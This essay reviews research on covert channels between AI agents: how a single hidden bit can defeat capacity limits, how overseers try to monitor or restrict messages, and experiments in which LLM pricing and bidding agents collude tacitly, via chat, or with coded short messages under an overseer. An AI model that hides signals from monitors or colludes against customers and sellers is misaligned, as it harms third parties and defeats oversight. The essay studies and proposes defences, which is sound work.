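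If noise affects both answers equally, a capacity of 0.01 bits per message means that a hidden yes or no arrives correctly 55.9% of the time. At that capacity, sending the whole record would take at least 100 million messages, or 274 years at 1,000 messages a day. To send the one fact, the sender can repeat the same answer in every message, and the recipient goes with the majority and guesses if there is a tie. This takes on the order of 100 messages, or about two and a half hours at the same rate.

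| Messages | Total capacity in bits | Recipient is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 100 | 1 | 88% |
| 200 | 2 | 95% |
| 400 | 4 | 99% |

A hundred messages have a total capacity of one bit, but the recipient is still wrong about the bit 12% of the time. Shannon's result that errors can be made rare applies to long messages, in which a code can protect many bits together. A sender with only one bit to send has to repeat it instead.

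### When a limit on messages helps

A limit of 20 messages would keep the lender's agent at 70% accuracy. That is too low for a lender that needs to be nearly certain before refusing a customer. But a lender that uses the guess on 10,000 customers would be right about 7,000 of them instead of 5,000, which could be worth a lot of money.

The operator would also have to apply the limit per customer, or per secret, rather than per job. If the limit is 20 messages per job and the same customer comes back for five jobs, the lender's agent gets 100 messages about a fact that may not have changed. And if the channel has no noise, limiting the number of messages hardly helps, because one free choice between two values in a form conveys the whole fact in the first message.

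Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, warned that a channel with zero long-run capacity can still leak a short secret. In one of their examples, the channel gets slower with use. The first bit takes one unit of time, the next takes two, then four, then eight. The channel's long-run capacity is zero, but it delivers four bits without error in 15 units. Another channel with zero capacity sends 100 bits perfectly at the start and only noise after that.

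They proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The operator decides how short a message can be and still matter, and how quickly and accurately it would have to arrive. For the loan, the operator might rule that no one-bit fact may get through with more than 60% accuracy while the customer is applying. At 0.01 bits per message, this rule allows four messages.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a related distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information has leaked and systems that fail only if information leaks fast enough. The loan negotiation is the first kind, because it fails once a single bit has leaked, however slowly.

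### How a short signal selects a plan

The idea that a small signal can have large effects comes from game theory. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates it with the game of chicken. In a version with two selling agents, each can push for a contract or yield. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

| | Second yields | Second pushes |
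|---|---|---|
| First yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First pushes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both agents would do well by yielding, but if either expects the other to yield, it does better by pushing. Without a signal, one stable outcome is that the same agent always pushes and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. Another is that each agent pushes at random a third of the time. Both then push in one round out of nine, and each averages about 4.67.

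Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells without a clash, each equally likely, and tells each agent only its own instruction. An agent told to push knows that the other was told to yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have either instruction, so it gets an average of 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both therefore obey, they never clash, and each averages 5. Aumann calls this a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning that no agent gains by departing from its instruction as long as the others follow theirs.

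Each suggestion takes at most one bit because the agents already know the game and what each suggestion means, so the signal only has to select a plan. The suggestions also have to be private, because an agent told to yield would push instead if it knew the other would yield too.

In the loan example, the lender's agent likewise has two plans ready, to lend or to refuse, and the hidden bit selects one. The parallel is loose, because Aumann's mediator chooses at random and reveals nobody's secrets, and no outsider is harmed in his model. Schroeder de Witt credits Aumann with the point about small signals and claims only its implication for confinement as new, which is that limiting the size of a leak does not necessarily limit the harm.

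### When a capacity limit does cap the harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, an operator can still infer limited harm from limited capacity if at least one of three things is true:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties cannot single out a harmful fact together.
- The remaining capacity is below the information in the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary software usually meets the first condition, but an operator can't assume that a capable language model does. Keeping the parties from singling out a fact is difficult if they are copies of one model or if the task makes the choice obvious. In the security incident that Dineen and colleagues simulated, for example, both agents could tell from the recipient's job which secret mattered.

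Keeping a channel below the information in the fact can be hard because the fact may contain very little. If one customer in a hundred has a certain diagnosis, learning whether a particular customer has it takes only 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Even below that limit, the recipient can still make good guesses, though not be certain. Twenty messages in the loan example can carry only 0.2 bits about a one-bit fact, yet they raise the recipient's accuracy from 50% to 70%. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter standard, writing that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the fact.

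A theorem in *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), a paper on how programs should spend their computing time, shows how little is enough. If a decision can cost at most L, a signal can improve it by at most

L × √(I / 2)

on average, where I is the information in the signal in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). For 0.01 bits this gives 5.9% of L, almost exactly the improvement from one message in the table. If $50,000 is at stake and the lender's gain is the customer's loss, such a leak does at most about $2,900 of harm on average. So a small enough total leak does cap the harm, but the cap falls slowly. To reduce it to a tenth, the overseer has to reduce the leak to a hundredth.

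Shannon's measure can also make a channel look safer than it is. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a leak of ℓ bits as one that can multiply the chance of guessing a fact about the secret by up to 2^ℓ. This can be any fact, including one the recipient picks after seeing the message. In the loan example, one message raises the chance of a right guess from 50% to 56%. By this measure it leaks 0.16 bits, sixteen times the channel's Shannon capacity.

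By the same measure, one bit can't expose a random four-digit PIN, since it can raise the chance of guessing it from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2 in 10,000. But it can raise the chance of guessing the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question from 50% to 100%.

### Tying the message to the task

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) tested a restriction that nearly removes one private bit from an agent's messages in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. A small language model read synthetic incident reports and wrote messages that a fixed program used to send each incident to one of 16 destinations. Each report also contained a private yes-or-no fact unrelated to the destination. With free text, a colluding sender conveyed this fact in all 8,192 test messages. It still directed 98.6% of the incidents correctly, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

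The researchers then had software replace each message with a standard label for the destination it named, or with a rejection. Seventeen possible labels can carry 4.1 bits, so limiting the number of labels would not by itself protect a one-bit private fact. But the incident determines which label is correct, so the sender can choose a different one only by misdirecting the incident. Since the sender misdirected 1.4% of incidents, a label could carry at most 0.028 bits about the private fact, and no recipient could guess the fact correctly more than 51.4% of the time. This holds even if the two agents share a secret key. Replacing the messages with labels did not change where any incident went.

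The bound applies to one message. Suppose the same private yes-or-no fact applies to 100 incidents, and the sender misdirects 2.8% of them if the answer is yes and none if it is no. Its average error rate is still 1.4% if both answers are equally common. But if the answer is yes, a recipient that later learns which incidents were misdirected has a 94% chance of seeing at least one error. An operator would therefore need to look for patterns in the errors as well as count them. As Pandey and colleagues note, the method also doesn't cover recipients that need free text, or a loan negotiation in which many replies would be acceptable.

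### How strong is the argument?

Schroeder de Witt's note reports no experiment and cites other people's work for its premises. The evidence is thinnest for the premise that agents share a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, had more than 20 models answer questions with the aim of matching a partner's answer. The models often did as well as people or better, but they did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture or on common sense about numbers. Rippin and colleagues found that separate agents often agreed on a broad approach to hidden communication but rarely on every detail. Neither experiment tested whether agents searching a long record for its most damaging fact would pick the same one. Such a test would be easy to run and directly relevant to the argument.

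The agents share a codebook, so they need fewer bits. One might also object that this is only data compression, and that the theory of confinement always allowed for clever codes. Schroeder de Witt agrees that it is compression but thinks the objection misses that the agents choose which information to keep according to the damage it will do.

Even without a strategic agent, the size of a leak can be a poor guide to its harm. Issa and colleagues repeat an example by Smith that works for a 128-bit key. One program reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing, which averages 16.2 bits. Another always reveals the first 17 bits. The second program leaks more on average but does less harm, because the key stays practically impossible to guess. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already measured leaks by their use to an adversary. He writes that the researcher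 specifies what the adversary wants in that work, whereas agents can pick the target themselves.

The argument does not apply to harms that require a lot of information. A competitor that wants to copy an engine needs most of the drawings, and even a well-chosen bit will not help it build anything. Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary capacity limits work where harm is spread over many bits. How much his argument matters in practice therefore depends on how often a few facts decide the outcome. His examples are loan defaults, diagnoses, security criteria and membership of a protected group. Such facts are common in decisions about individual people.

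Overseers also gain from more capable models. Schroeder de Witt replies that they mostly get better at monitoring, probing and reducing capacity, which he argues don't reliably limit harm. Agents meanwhile get better at hiding messages and choosing what to send. This reply is plausible but incomplete, because a more capable overseer could also work out which fact in a record is the most damaging and remove it before the agent sees the record. Pandey and colleagues' result suggests that a well-designed restriction can protect even a single bit, at least where the task has one right answer. An overseer could also check whether the lender's decisions follow a fact the lender should not know. Schroeder de Witt allows for such checks but doubts that they will always reveal the problem in time.

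The recipient also has to believe the sender. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026), which is about agents in mobile networks, analyzes messages that the sender gives up nothing by sending. The further apart two agents' aims are, the more the recipient expects exaggeration and the less it can learn. Once the gap reaches a quarter on the paper's scale, the recipient learns nothing, however much capacity the channel has. So the argument is strongest for agents that share a goal, such as copies of one model given the same task. This fits Schroeder de Witt's view that operators should work on agents' incentives and common knowledge, though he concedes that it is unclear what tools could control common knowledge.

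### "Leave this market"

A retaliatory bid is about as short as a message can be. When NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, it only had to tell NextWave to leave Canton, because NextWave knew the rest from the published bids. That one bit settled who got the Canton license, on which NextWave had just bid $861,000.

Rival bidders have opposed aims, so NextWave would have had little reason to believe a threat that risked nothing. NorthCoast made its threat believable by risking $1.3 million on a license it apparently did not want. Agents with opposed aims might similarly have to harm themselves to be believed, for example by spoiling part of their own work, and an overseer is more likely to notice that than an odd choice of words.

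The auctions also allow a rough comparison between reducing capacity and removing shared knowledge. Firms kept retaliating after the FCC made them choose bids from a menu, which reduced how much information a bid amount could carry. Retaliation seems to have become rarer only when anonymous bidding kept firms from knowing whom to punish and who was punishing them. The evidence for that drop is weak, but the pattern fits the idea that the effect of a short message depends mostly on what both sides already know.

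## Can agents coordinate without sending any message?

Two gas stations on the same corner can keep prices high without their owners speaking. Suppose each earns $200 a day while both charge a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns $350 for one day, but the rival then matches the cut and each earns $100 a day from then on. By the end of the third day, the station that cut its price has earned $550 instead of $600. If both owners can see each other's prices and work this out, neither cuts. This is tacit collusion, which means coordinating against others' interests without an explicit agreement. An overseer can't prevent it by reading or rewriting messages, because the owners send none.

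Pricing algorithms at German gas stations seem to have coordinated even though they had no way to communicate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose by about 36% after stations adopted the algorithms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

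### Simple programs that learn to bid low

Even programs that cannot plan to retaliate may end up bidding as if they had a deal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two learning programs bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to each. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The winner paid its own bid in a first-price auction and the loser's bid in a second-price auction. Under either rule, two bidders competing in a single auction should both bid 0.95.

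The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score, Q, for each possible bid as an estimate of its long-run profit. A program usually makes the bid with the highest score and occasionally tries another at random. After each auction, it updates the score of the bid it made:

new Q = 0.95 × old Q + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest Q).

The scores were the programs' only memory, so neither could follow a rule such as "bid high if my rival bid high last time." Over 1,000 runs, the second-price auctions always ended at 0.95. In the first-price auctions, revenue averaged 0.24.

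Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what the higher bidder learns. If both programs bid 0.20, each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one of them tries 0.60 in a second-price auction, it still pays 0.20 and earns 0.80, as it would with any winning bid, so it has no reason to lower its bid. In a first-price auction, it earns 0.40 with a bid of 0.60 but 0.75 with a bid of 0.25, so it learns to win by as little as possible. The loser also tries other bids. The two programs therefore tend to settle on the same low bid again in first-price auctions, while in second-price auctions they move up to 0.95.

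The experiments gave less support to other explanations. Second-price auctions still became competitive when the programs started at low bids, and mostly did when the programs could try only neighboring bids. But when the researchers gave the programs an artificial push toward low bids, second-price auctions also tended to settle below 0.95.

Telling each bidder the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions competitive too. With this information, a program can calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all its scores at once. Suppose both programs move from 0.30 to 0.40. Without the information, their scores for 0.30 are still higher, so they tend to return to it. With it, each program calculates that 0.30 would now lose and lowers its score for that bid. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising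 auctions to the first-price format.

However, the low bids may depend on the kind of program that is bidding. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the loss of revenue to specific versions of Q-learning used by identical bidders.

### Language models that set prices

Language models need much less practice to coordinate without messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They saw each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level.

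Fear of retaliation seems to be part of why the agents set high prices. The researchers rewound finished runs to an earlier point, added worries about a price war to an agent's notes, and restarted the runs from there. The agent then set higher prices than it had the first time.

The wording of the instructions also affects whether agents collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when agents were told to avoid undermining profitability, but in only 29% when they were told that undercutting a rival can increase sales. An operator who only wants better results may encourage collusion by accident. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tuning prompts for profit made tacit collusion more stable, including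 in market settings not used for the tuning.

### Adding a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how much a chat channel adds if agents can already collude without messages. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, went through eight rounds of sealed bids, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. The prompt explained how to send messages but gave no purpose for them, and agents could stay silent.

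Sellers used the channel to agree on minimum prices and to take turns winning. OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the 13 models tested, scored each game for illegality on a scale of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores are o3's judgment of what the agents wrote and do not measure how much chat raised prices.

When the researchers blocked messages between sellers, some sellers made arrangements with buyers. A Claude Opus 4 agent agreed to ask for 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 52. This helped the pair get around the competition, but it is a less convincing case of collusion than sellers fixing a minimum price, because most trade involves a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price.

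Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared prices with and without chat. Each lot cost the five GPT-4.1 sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the five buyers, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, an overseer model read the sellers' messages, and the sellers knew they could lose their trading license for colluding. In others, the sellers received a message from the CEO threatening to decommission any seller that did not keep up healthy profit margins.

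| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $86.18–89.69 | $613 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $88.06–92.87 | $451 |
| Chat, with an overseer | $86.24 | $85.15–87.30 | $365 |
| Chat, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $95.84–96.60 | $378 |
| Chat, with both | $96.16 | $95.65–96.55 | $450 |

Chat clearly led to more attempts at coordination. Sellers with chat got $2.81 more per trade on average, although the intervals overlap. But they earned less in total, which implies that they made fewer trades.

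Prices were lowest when an overseer was watching. If the overseer gave the sellers' messages its worst score, each later message could be no longer than five characters. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate, with messages such as "~" or "↓", apparently meaning that the others should hold or lower their prices. The limit was a weak one on capacity, because five characters can carry about 86 bits if a sender may choose from the roughly 150,000 in Unicode, the standard character set. The experiment can't separate the limit's effect from that of the reprimand and the threat to the license.

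When the CEO put pressure on the sellers, prices were about $96 whether or not anyone was watching. The CEO wrote that management tracked the average price of each agent's trades, so each seller had its own reason to hold out for a high price even if the others did not. Reading the chat could not remove that reason.

### Bidding alike without trying

Two copies of a model may also harm a seller by bidding alike. If two bids are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 0.67, but if they are always identical, it averages only 0.50, so the seller receives less. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove that when bids are matched in this way and drawn afresh each round, a test that examines one bidder at a time flags the pair no more often than it flags honest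 bidders.

They then looked for such links among language models. They gave 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts each and had the resulting 60 agents bid on the same made-up orders for 200 rounds. They removed the part of each bid that the order's visible features could explain and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated. They repeated this at five temperature settings, which control how random a model's choice of words is.

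| Temperature | Correlation, same model | 95% interval | Correlation, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

At a temperature of 0.3, agents based on the same model bid slightly alike, while agents based on different models did not. The association between same-model agents' bids ranged from +0.17 to −0.05 at that setting, depending on the developer. It weakened as the temperature rose, and this trend is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), although 0.3 is the only setting at which the confidence interval excludes zero. A higher temperature also nearly doubled the spread of bids, so an operator who raised it to weaken the association would make bidding less predictable.

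A correlation of 0.053 does little harm by itself. Suppose two bids each follow a normal distribution with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $10. The higher bid averages $105.64 if the bids are independent and $105.49 at this correlation, a loss of 15 cents. At a correlation of 1, the loss would be $5.64.

Even a stronger link could go unnoticed. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. These bidders do not run language models, but the data show how much bids move together in a real market. To flag no more than 5% of pairs with no known common owner, a test would need a correlation threshold somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81. More data did not lower this threshold. Five bidders who kept their correlations just under 0.50 could cost sellers 4.6% of their revenue.

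Part of the difficulty is that one company may lawfully bid under several names, and its bids then look just like those of colluding rivals. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to catch conspirators. When they counted each name separately, the market on one day was as concentrated as one with 15 equal bidders. When they grouped the names by operator, it was as concentrated as one with between four and five. An operator of AI agents could similarly count the models behind them.

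Honest bidders may also bid alike because they have the same information. In *Beyond Independent Values*, Sheng and Guo (2026) had language models bid for advertising space in a chatbot's answer after seeing the same conversation and the same signal of demand. The bids were correlated at 0.78 when the agents judged the conversation for themselves and at 0.06 when they were instructed to calculate. Sheng and Guo's auction uses the correlation rather than trying to suppress it, by treating a rival's high bid as evidence that the winner would pay more. It earned 6.2% more than a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price.

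### More rivals and different models

Restricting messages does not prevent these forms of coordination, so remedies have to reduce what agents gain from coordinating or make it harder. Cramton and Schwartz recommend more competition. In the auction they studied, signaling bidders got discounts about half as large on the block where competition was strongest.

Keppo and colleagues tested this and several other changes on language models that set prices without exchanging messages. Except where noted in the table, the sellers were identical copies of a version of DeepSeek-R1 that valued future profits.

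| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| Two, one of which values only the current round | 10% |
| Two, one of which cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two, a larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

Adding one rival may not be enough to prevent collusion. Five sellers never settled into collusion within 1,000 rounds, but three reached higher prices than two. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that a third bidder raised revenue in first-price auctions without ending the low bids. In Garra's experiment, adding an active newcomer worked better than warnings or penalties and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark. Adding competitors suits an operator that buys from several competing agents, but it has no obvious equivalent for two agents that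 share one job.

Idowu and colleagues propose using agents built on different models, since copies are more likely to settle on the same plan. The evidence that this helps is mixed. A Q-learning program disrupted collusion because it did not respond to a language model's attempts to keep prices stable. But a larger and a smaller language model colluded almost as well as two of the same size, with the larger one leading. Both came from the same family, so this was a weak test of diversity. When Agrawal and colleagues mixed models from two developers, the average price was $89.37, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers alone and $88.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers alone. The intervals overlapped, and the mixed group earned the most in total.

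Using different models should help most when coordination depends on a common origin. Xu and colleagues' correlated bids are one example. Another is the passing of traits from one model to another through numbers, which happens only if the two share a base model. Using different models should help less when agents match a rival's high price, because any capable model can work out that strategy.

### Sealed bids and less feedback

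Klemperer favors sealed bids where collusion is a danger. Each bidder makes one final offer, so nobody can signal during the auction or punish a rival for competing. But the item is less likely to go to whoever values it most, and a winner may pay far more than it needed to. When Brazil sold the bank Banespa, the Spanish bank BSCH bid over 7 billion reals, more than three times the next offer. In Klemperer's compromise, the Anglo-Dutch auction, the price rises openly until two bidders remain, and then each makes a sealed offer.

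Sealed bids lose much of their advantage when the same bidders keep meeting, as Klemperer acknowledges. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs bid without seeing each other's offers, and so did the language models that used chat to form cartels. Idowu and colleagues suggest having agents interact only once, which an operator can approximate by giving them new pseudonyms and pairing them at random. The evidence that this would work for AI agents is indirect. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two sellers that valued only the current round charged roughly the competitive price. Limiting agents to one interaction would not stop copies of an agent from bidding alike, because they can read the same order in the same way without any history.

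Idowu and colleagues also propose delaying feedback or reporting only totals, so that agents can't easily check whether others are keeping to a deal. In the closest test, Keppo and colleagues hid a rival's past prices from one of two sellers, which cut the excess price from 22% to 7%. With GPT-5-mini, the excess price fell from 57% to 42%, a proportionally smaller drop. Neither result shows what a delay would do, because that seller never saw the prices at all.

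This advice seems to conflict with the finding that more feedback made first-price auctions competitive. The difference may lie in the bidders' memory. In *Market Design for AI Algorithms*, Banchio and Skrzypacz describe simulations by Decarolis and colleagues in which programs remembered past play and more detailed information tended to lower the auctioneer's revenue. Memory lets a program use others' bids to spot and punish a rival that competes, as well as to improve its own bid. Language-model agents often keep notes, so the warning probably applies to them. An operator could withhold names and history but still tell each agent how a different bid would have done. With only two bidders, though, even that would reveal the rival's bid to the loser.

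### Penalties and rewards for reporting

The Justice Department's suits against three bidders over coded bids came with proposed settlements, so they did little to clarify the law. Klemperer wrote in 2002 that the legal status of much of this behavior was still ambiguous. He preferred better auction designs because outlawing all of it would take cumbersome rules. Firms may also keep signaling without publicly admitting it. During Germany's 2000 auction of mobile licenses, firms would not officially confirm any signaling, but one operator privately told the Financial Times that it had changed the last digit of a bid as a semi-serious signal.

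The law can apply to some pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage over the use of competitors' nonpublic data in its software, which recommends rents to landlords. But Xu and colleagues point out that correlated bidding leaves no agreement for a court to find. The companies may not know that their agents' bids are linked.

An operator can penalize agents directly. Idowu and colleagues list lower scores, loss of tools or communication channels, and temporary or permanent exclusion as possible penalties. Lower scores have the most evidence. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, Q-learning programs lost points whenever their price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew.

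Garra tried a similar penalty on language models, subtracting expected damages from their profits. The penalty was based on a theoretical model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but fixed fines do not. It brought prices close to the competitive level, whereas a warning in the prompt had only a partial effect. Keppo and colleagues got a much larger effect from an instruction to avoid collusion, which moved GPT-5-mini's prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. A company that profits from high prices has little reason to give such an instruction, and outsiders would struggle to check that it had.

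Garra could compare prices with a known competitive level because the experiment specified what customers would buy at each price. Nobody has such a benchmark for most of the work agents do. A penalty on high prices would also miss copies that harm a seller by bidding alike, because neither copy's bids look unusual on their own.

Rewards for reporting are meant to make colluders distrust each other. In human cartels, the first firm to confess often escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents similar immunity, or paying other agents a bounty for reporting collusion. They describe a proposal by Banerjee that would guarantee the income of the first seller to cut its price, but only if its rivals tried to punish it. If the guarantee works, sellers rush to cut prices and nobody has to pay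 out the guarantee.

For AI agents, this is still mostly a proposal. Agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An overseer would find it hard to verify a report based on an agent's own account of its reasoning. Some agents would also have nothing to report. A Q-learning program that bids 0.25 has no representation of being part of a scheme, and two copies that bid alike may have no information that the other exists.

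### Copies, blame and useful cooperation

Penalties and rewards work only if they can affect an agent's future. But a company can copy an agent, reset it, or alter it slightly and release it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues note that nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent. Punishing the company would avoid this problem, since a company is harder to replace, but the company might then be punished for behavior it neither wanted nor programmed.

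Assigning blame within a group of agents is also hard. When prices rise, each agent may have only responded sensibly to the others, with no single message or decision causing the harm. Investigators of a human cartel can look for the person who proposed the deal, but the cause of a learned behavior may be spread across a model's training.

Useful cooperation can look the same as collusion. Two maintenance agents that leave each other's servers alone avoid doing the same repair twice, while two sales agents that leave each other's customers alone can charge those customers more. Both cases might produce the same pattern in the logs, and an overseer could distinguish them only by asking who the arrangement harms. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties could make agents avoid useful cooperation as well as collusion.
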